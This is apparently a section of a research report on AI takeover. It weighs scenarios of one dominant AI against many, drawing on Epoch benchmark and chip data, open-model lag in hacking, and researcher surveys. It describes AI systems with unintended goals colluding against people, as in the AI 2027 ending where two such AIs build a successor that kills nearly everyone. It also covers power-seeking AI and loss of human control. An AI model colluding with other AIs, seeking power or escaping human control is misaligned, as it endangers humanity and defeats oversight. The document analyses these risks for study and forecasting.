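The leader's AI systems would probably cooperate more easily than a coalition of governments would. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can exchange information very quickly and that copies of one model, such as most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, are less likely to have conflicting aims.

However, copies of a model do not automatically have the same goal. Two copies of a chess program have opposing goals when they play each other. Copies working for different companies might likewise compete, unless training had given them a shared goal that took priority over their instructions. To prevent collusion, Drexler proposes building AI systems that differ from one another and having them compete and check one another's work. This is harder if only a few companies supply the underlying models.

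### Bargains between AI systems

A balance of power among AI systems might not protect people even if it lasted. In a 2022 essay listing reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that many equally powerful AI systems could cooperate well enough to act as one. The blog Bayesian Investor contrasts this fear with the more hopeful proposal that a variety of AI systems would provide checks and balances like those in the US constitution.

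*AI 2027* describes such a bargain in one of its two endings. The leading American and Chinese AI systems have both acquired goals their developers did not intend. They negotiate and together design a successor that serves a compromise between their goals. Both governments accept the successor because they believe it will enforce a peace treaty, and it eventually kills nearly everyone. The successor ends up as the world's only ruler, although neither original system defeated the other.

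Rival AI systems might prefer a deal to a war. Suppose two equally strong systems are competing for resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of them. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so fighting is worth 40 on average. Dividing everything evenly without a war gives each 50. People get a share in this deal only if they can threaten or offer something the AI systems care about.

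The calculation assumes that both sides will keep the agreement. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to ensure this by verifying each other's reasoning or by jointly building a system that both trust. Nobody has shown how to do this with large neural networks, whose behavior even their developers struggle to explain. Today's AI systems therefore have no obvious way to prove their intentions to each other, though superintelligent systems might find one.

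Rivals sometimes cooperate against outsiders, but not always. European states had fought one another for centuries, yet at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for dividing Africa without inviting any African rulers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a profession, a jargon and long working relationships, but they don't generally conspire against the public, because they are part of it, value the law to some degree and can go to prison for breaking it. Whether AI systems would behave more like the lawyers depends on their goals and on how much they still need people.

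### Rulers who use AI deliberately

A government or company could also deliberately use obedient AI to centralise power. Bostrom distinguishes the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. Thousands of engineers might build a superintelligence that a handful of executives or officials control.

Even dictators have always needed soldiers, police and administrators, who could refuse orders or change sides. AI systems that did this work would remove that check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a small group could seize power if AI systems were loyal to it, openly or secretly, or if it alone had access to the best ones. More obedient AI would be less likely to pursue goals of its own, but could make this kind of takeover easier.

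The objections about physical power and slow adoption are weaker for a government, which already has an army, power stations and factories and can order its departments to adopt AI. Resistance from other countries remains a serious obstacle, as do courts, elections and, until AI can replace them, employees who refuse to cooperate.

Drexler's own plan for security raises a similar problem. To prevent any AI system from taking over, his security services would monitor the physical capabilities of everyone who might be dangerous and have ample resources to stop them. He wants these services to be impartial and defensive, but admits he cannot answer the deep questions they raise about law and constitutional order. Whatever its intentions, an organisation that could detect and defeat every challenger would have much of the power of a singleton.

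### Losing control without a single ruler

Most objections to the takeover scenario concern a takeover by a single system. People could also lose control to many competing AI systems, so ruling out a single dominant system would not show that AI is safe.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the danger into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

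| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build superficially attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause very great harm | 65% |
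| Together, they permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%. None of the premises requires one system to defeat the others. The fifth premise concerns the total power gained by all the systems, and Carlsmith does not treat a sudden or concentrated takeoff as essential to the argument. One system might control a bank's accounts, another a power grid and a third the software that monitors them both. People might be unable to regain control of any of these, even if the three systems had never agreed on anything.

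In Carlsmith's argument, at least some AI systems seek power. Power-seeking matters less in a scenario that the AI researcher Andrew Critch described in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In this scenario, companies automate more and more of their management because automated firms make decisions and deals faster. These firms begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, energy and machines. Their remaining human directors no longer understand the business well enough to redirect it, and a firm that slowed down to let them catch up would lose its customers. Eventually this network, which Critch calls the "production web", uses up or damages things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable air.

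The scenario is an extreme version of the problem Schneider noticed, which arises when separately tested AI services interact. The harm can occur even if each company's AI system does what its managers ask and conceals nothing. Competition between the companies causes the harm, so replacing any one system would not stop it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this reasoning from companies to economies, governments and cultures. It argues that these serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and participation. A government that relies on income tax needs its citizens to be educated, healthy and reasonably willing to cooperate. If most of its revenue came from AI companies and AI systems did most of its work, it would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Some states that depend on oil revenue already have a weaker version of this problem.

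The effects could reinforce one another. As people earned a smaller share of income, they would have less money to influence politics. Governments that listened to them less might write laws that favoured further automation. AI systems that produced most news and entertainment could make the change seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way without any AI system attempting a coup.

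One objection is that people would still own the companies and have the vote. They could be rich from dividends without working, and voters could tax AI companies to support the population. But property and voting rights last only as long as institutions enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that those institutions would no longer depend on the people whose rights they enforce. How serious this is depends on whether laws and customs that developed while people were economically necessary would survive once people no longer were.

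Slow adoption helps by giving people years to notice the problem and change the rules, but it also makes each step easier to accept. A bank that lets AI approve small loans this year and large ones next year may have good reasons both times, and nobody ever has to decide whether people should keep control of lending.

The two dangers can also require opposite remedies. Spreading AI among many companies and countries makes it harder for one of them to control the rest, but also increases the competition that drives Critch's scenario. An authority able to restrain that competition everywhere could prevent the production web, but it would need the power to overrule every company and government on Earth.

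## How concentrated AI capability is in practice

The takeover argument starts with one system getting so far ahead that no rival can match it. If a developer were already on that path, its models should stay at the top of the rankings for longer and by wider margins, and it should have a growing share of the world's AI chips.

### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Each benchmark distinguishes between models for only a limited time, because at first most models fail nearly all of it and later the best ones all score close to 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

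*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, explains the method. Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, its difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(C − D)</sup>)

A program then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. For example, suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.2:

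| Model's capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

The two strongest models score almost the same on the easy benchmark but differ by 38 percentage points on the hard one. Epoch can compare an old model tested only on the easy benchmark with a new model tested only on the hard one by using models tested on both to link the two.

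Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intends a 10-point gain to mean the same amount of progress anywhere on it. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. As with other benchmarks, developers can train their models to do well on popular tests, and a model that is excellent in one field can get a low overall score.

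### Seventeen changes of leader

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader from then until the summer of 2026. The median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4's, at a little over three months.

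These figures count models rather than companies, so they include times when a company's new model overtook its own earlier one. Epoch AI lists the record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first five are o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro, and all except Gemini came from OpenAI. OpenAI therefore led for more than six months, from September 2024 until the end of March 2025, although neither o1-mini nor o1 led for much more than three. Leads also get shorter when companies release models more often, even if the gap between the companies stays the same.

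The scores themselves are better evidence about that gap. Epoch's data from May 2026 include these models:

| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
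| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

The four American models score within about 4 points of one another. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, so 4 points is less than four months of progress. Their ranges overlap so much that their order is uncertain.

The race was still close in the autumn on a different index that also combines several benchmarks. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second and Meta third among the laboratories. In November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place. These changes don't add to Epoch's count of 17, because the two indexes use different tests and can have different leaders.

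TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. In Anthropic's own results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on one test of automation, by 53.9% to 51.4%. A developer far ahead of its rivals would probably not trail on a benchmark it had chosen to report.

### How far behind open-weight models are

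Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the models. The best of these models therefore limit how far a company or government can fall behind, because either can always start from the latest one.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the overall leader from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the overall leader was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

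The four-month estimate is generous to open models, because Epoch counts them as having caught up when they might plausibly be as good as the old leader. If their best-estimate score has to be higher than the old leader's, the lag becomes six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train for. *How far behind are open models* compares separate sets of public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

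The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open models lag the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

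Epoch AI's research collection, *Open-weight models*, puts open models' lag in cyber capability at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, as the best open one. Epoch and AISI used different benchmarks, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the lag grew after AISI's tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its open model V4 was 3 to 6 months behind the leaders. The estimates broadly place followers months rather than years behind.

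### What a lag in months hides

A lag in months suggests that the follower can now do everything the leader could do a few months ago, but it doesn't show how much the leader has gained since. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. GLM-5.2 came out two months after those jumps but matched models from before them. AISI says the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

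One simulated attack has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. GPT-5.5, which is two months older, can complete all 32, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). An attacker who needs the data at the end gets nothing from completing a third of the steps, so a modest difference on an index can determine whether an attack succeeds. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also lack active defenders, so they are easier targets than a well-defended company.

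The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also ran its own tests on GLM-5.2. It concluded that the model was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

A lead can also be less valuable when a weaker model is good enough for the task. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker therefore doesn't need the best model to exploit those flaws. A leader gains a decisive strategic advantage only if it reaches a capability that matters for control and uses it before rivals reach it too. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to repair weaknesses with the best closed models before others get similar abilities.

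### Chips and money

Computing power is concentrated, but in a group of companies rather than a single one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip:

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
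| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind in computing power is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The estimate for OpenAI relies on its own disclosures of electrical capacity, while those for DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how their parent companies divide their chips. OpenAI had about 2.8 times as much computing power as SpaceXAI. If a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes 1,000 times more effective compute, a 2.8-fold advantage is only about 15% of such a jump on a logarithmic scale.

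The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest went to other work, such as choosing advertisements and social media posts, or to smaller developers and cloud customers.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two-thirds of the total, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Renting makes them dependent on the owners, some of which are also their competitors, but lets a successful company expand quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year to rent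 all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of another.

Revenue pays for this expansion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, about three times what it spent in 2025.

In an illustrative projection by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their use every year, while the world total triples. Their combined share would reach about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. There would still be two leading companies, and the calculation doesn't show which would be ahead.

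Growth at that pace would also become very hard to pay for. Epoch expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers used most of the chips, they could keep quadrupling only if this investment more than doubled every year. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. The current trend makes domination by a few companies more likely over the next several years, but it can't continue for long at ordinary rates of economic growth.

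### Models withheld from the public

Public rankings can also miss a leading company that doesn't release its best model. In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. According to Transformer, AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the most capable model at individual hacking tasks, and it seemed about as good as Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out a complete attack. In this case, the withheld model had little advantage over one the public could use.

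Transformer also wrote that a leak that week involving Mythos suggested Anthropic's security was too weak to protect dangerous capabilities. A company may lose its lead if it can't keep its models secure.

Some withheld models are no more intelligent than public ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations verified by Anthropic can use Mythos. Fable's scores are therefore a reasonable guide to both models' general ability, but not to Mythos's ability in the restricted fields. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. Such restrictions concentrate power over who may use an ability, even when several companies have it.

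Unannounced internal models are a bigger problem for the rankings. Epoch scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks, and it warns that laboratories don't always release their most capable systems, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for instance, is listed as unreleased in Epoch's May data and has no score.

Suppose two companies release models that both score 160. One has no better model, while the other has an unreleased model that would score 170 and uses it for research. They would tie on the index, although the second company would be more than eight months ahead at the current rate of progress. It might also widen its lead by using the hidden model to build the next one. Withholding a model for long costs a company revenue it needs, but a few months could be enough if progress were already very fast.

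### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Epoch's index shows fast progress, but no continuing acceleration. The best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the horizon is doubling about every four months. This resembles the growth model's exponential case more than its runaway case. The slope changed in 2024, but this coincided with a new type of model and is not evidence that AI had begun to automate research.

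Anthropic has published more direct measurements of its own work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so errors in how those models define leading a project could affect it.

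The growth from 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but it measures AI's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, all the work together would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with projects that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work and wait for experiments to finish.

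Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. This too is the company's own assessment, but it fits the arithmetic and the steady rise in Epoch's index. AI's share of research can grow rapidly before the pace of progress changes much.

So far, several companies, most of them American, have competed closely, with open-weight models months behind. This does not rule out one company pulling far ahead later. If a company's AI began to improve itself rapidly, the company would see this first in its own research. Outsiders who relied on public benchmarks would learn of it only when the company released a model or used one in a way that others noticed.

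## What surveys of researchers show

Rankings and chip counts describe the race so far, so they can't show whether most AI researchers consider a future centralised superintelligence unlikely. Several surveys offer indirect evidence, but only one small poll seems to have asked AI researchers to choose between one AI and many.

### The Emerj interviews

Emerj, a market research company that covers AI in business, interviewed 32 researchers with doctorates. Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* reports their answers when asked whether AI would unite or fragment as it develops, and why. Unification meant that one intelligence would eventually direct all the others, while fragmentation meant that separate AI systems would continue to develop side by side, probably with competing goals. About 58% of respondents expected fragmentation, 21% expected unification, and 21% answered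 "neither" or "both".

The article has no date. It mentions tensions between the United States and China over the 5G rollout, and its earliest forecasts begin in 2021, so the interviews probably took place around 2019 or 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

Emerj doesn't say how many people gave each answer, but the three percentages fit 24 answers, divided 14, 5 and 5. They can't come from 32 answers, because 18 out of 32 is 56% and 19 is 59%. Emerj also gives 17% and 13% as the shares for two particular reasons, which would be 4 and 3 people out of 24. No other total up to 32 fits all five percentages. If this inference from rounding is correct, the majority consists of 14 people and would disappear if two of them changed their minds. Even if Emerj had picked the 24 at random, the true share among all researchers could plausibly be from 39% to 76%.

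The wording is another problem, because "unite" suggests a merger. The sociologist James Hughes, one of the respondents, thought that a Chinese government AI was unlikely to merge with one from Google or Russia. He may well be right, but an AI system that outgrew its rivals would not have to merge with them. The most common reason for expecting fragmentation was that competition would keep AI systems apart, which is compatible with believing that there will be several superintelligences. Other respondents expected fragmentation because they doubted that anyone would build a general AI at all. Andras Kornai, for example, rejected the premise of superintelligence and expected people to remain unsurpassed as general intelligences while specialised algorithms overtook them in many fields.

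Respondents who expected unification also disagreed about how it would happen. Roman Yampolskiy thought the best algorithms and shared data would converge on one superintelligence, while Eyal Amir expected a winner-takes-all market in data to leave only large companies. None of those who expected slow, steady progress in AI predicted unification. This fits the argument that a slow takeoff gives rivals time to catch up, but with so few respondents it is only weak evidence.

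### What safety researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. They published the results in 2021. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and to estimate how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

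- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people really care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- Developments in AI make a war between people much worse.
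- People deliberately misuse AI outside such a war.

The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. For the single-system scenario, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less and a quarter answered 20% or more. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent.

These numbers all assume that a catastrophe has happened, so they are not forecasts. Suppose that two researchers both give the single-system scenario 10%, but one puts the chance of any AI catastrophe at 5% and the other at 50%. Their overall probabilities for the scenario are then 0.5% and 5%. The question also leaves out cases where a single system takes control without causing a catastrophe, perhaps on behalf of a government that rules tolerably well.

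Respondents did not reject the single-system scenario. On average, they thought it about as likely as each of the other four named scenarios. The averages for all five were between 15% and 18%, close to the 17% that a respondent with no idea would give each of the six options. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 6 (complete certainty).

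The strongest apparent sign of rejection is that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-system scenario since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that competing scenarios may explain this, because the probabilities have to add up to 100% and most of those scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years. A researcher who once gave the single system 60% might have cut that to 30% after learning of two other plausible routes to disaster, without finding any new fault in the original argument.

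The respondents had also chosen to work on the risks of AI or how to govern it, so researchers who build translation software or study vision might have answered very differently. The survey is good evidence that safety specialists disagreed in 2020, but it is not a reliable guide to the views of most AI researchers.

### Takeoff speed as a substitute

More surveys have asked how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of its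 arrival.

| Group | Replies / invitations | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 / 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 / 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 / 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 / 100 | 5% | 50% |
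| All | 170 / 549 | 10% | 75% |

The typical respondent thought a two-year takeoff unlikely but expected superintelligence within a generation of HLMI. However, 42% of the replies came from participants in the AGI conferences, who were already committed to pursuing general AI. The most cited authors gave lower probabilities for both periods. The average probability for two years was 19%, nearly double the median, because some respondents gave much higher probabilities than the rest.

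Sceptics may have been less willing to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire" and dismissed all discussion of imminent superintelligence as misguided. Müller and Bostrom tried to measure this response bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied, but only three then did. Those three did not expect HLMI to arrive especially late, but they are too few to represent everyone who did not reply.

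Takeoff speed is also an imperfect guide to the number of winners. Close rivals might both get through a two-year takeoff, and one company could still win during a ten-year takeoff if it used its early profits to buy most of the world's chips. A respondent who gives a two-year takeoff a 5% chance might therefore put the chance of a single ruler above or below 5%.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It uses a more demanding definition of HLMI, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey and lists the earlier ones. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the dates by which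 the researchers as a group thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving:

| Year of survey | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

In 2016, AI Impacts also asked about a version of the intelligence explosion argument. It says that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports how likely researchers thought it was that the argument was broadly correct:

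| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

In the 2016 survey, half of the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. Only about a quarter gave it a chance of 20% or less. Opinion was also divided in the 2022 survey, where the median answer was "about even chance", according to *2022 AI expert survey results*.

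Researchers were more confident about the longer term. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. In 2022, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. These answers suggest that most respondents expected superintelligence within decades of HLMI, but they don't show how many superintelligent systems respondents had in mind.

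The latest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. The results Portfolio reports are more about dates and dangers than takeoff speed. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Asked about the next 30 years, 46% were substantially or extremely concerned about a powerful AI system with the wrong goals, and about 70% were that concerned about authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations. Neither answer shows whether the respondent expected one dominant system or many.

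AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. With a response rate of about 10%, the results could be heavily biased, though the direction is unclear. The researchers who ran the survey also think it under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals used to find participants.

The wording of a question can change the results by decades. In the same survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2098, 56 years later than their date for HLMI. The two questions seem nearly equivalent, since machines that do every task better than people could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Researchers might also answer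 differently if asked whether AI will "unite" rather than whether one system will dominate.

Opinions also go out of date. The estimated date for HLMI moved by two years between 2016 and 2022, then by 12 years in the following year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chan and colleagues write that the best AI systems could complete only seconds-long research tasks in 2023 but can now complete some that take human experts hours or days. The Emerj interviews and the 2020 survey of safety researchers predate these changes, so neither is a reliable guide to what the same people would say now.

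### Recent polls on self-improvement and power

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. However, 16 doubted explosive growth for technical reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or data.

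Six interviewees worried that the first company or country to automate AI research would get far ahead of everyone else. One of them feared a winner-take-all race in which the winner would permanently control how AI developed. In their abstract, Field and colleagues describe the concentration of power as one of the most frequently raised concerns, but far more interviewees raised two others. Eighteen thought that automated research would make every other AI risk worse, and 17 feared that society would not adapt in time.

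The interviews also show that a survey's results could depend heavily on which researchers it reaches. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One academic said that colleagues who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers have the opposite incentive, because their employers need investors to believe in rapid progress. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through recommendations or professional contacts, so the study is more useful for understanding researchers' reasons than for estimating how common each view is.

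A more recent poll suggests that concern about self-improvement is widespread. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an online survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 26% said that AI could already improve itself recursively, and another 21% expected this within two years. Asked whether a self-improving system might pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30% found it very plausible and 33% somewhat plausible. The sample is small, and anyone who had published or contributed to AI research could qualify, including people whose papers hadn't been peer-reviewed. Respondents could also find the risk plausible without expecting the dangerous system to be the only one of its kind.

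MIT FutureTech assembled a broader panel of 272 specialists from universities, companies, governments and civil society to study AI risks. They rated 24 categories of risk over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) lists the centralisation of power among the five categories most likely to cause the worst harm. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 23.5% of the panel put it among their three greatest concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. This category is mainly about companies, governments and other groups that gain power through AI, so the findings support worries about a human ruler with obedient AI more than about an AI that rules by itself.

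In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. His poll is the oldest, and the only one with a direct question about machines taking over. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie did not distinguish a takeover by one machine from a takeover by many.

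### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

If many researchers do discount the takeover scenario, it matters whether they have considered the case for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who had studied or worked in machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 contacted. The survey measured their familiarity with AI safety terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

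Some 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, the power-seeking premise of the takeover argument, or had heard only the name. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract gives the misleading impression that only 21% had ever heard of it. Those who knew more about the idea were less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI system, compared with 41% of the others.

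Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, but the evidence for this is modest. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme and were both well informed and worried, which by itself would produce some correlation.

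The survey included a small experiment that could have helped separate these explanations. Some respondents read a short argument about the dangers of advanced technology, and others read a short, ordinary news story about AI. The passages had no clear effect on their opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if somebody explained the argument to them.

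Although 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them. About half expected sufficiently advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. This is relevant to whether an AI system would seek power, but none of the survey's nine statements was about whether a single system would end up with all of it.

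### The missing question about the Internet

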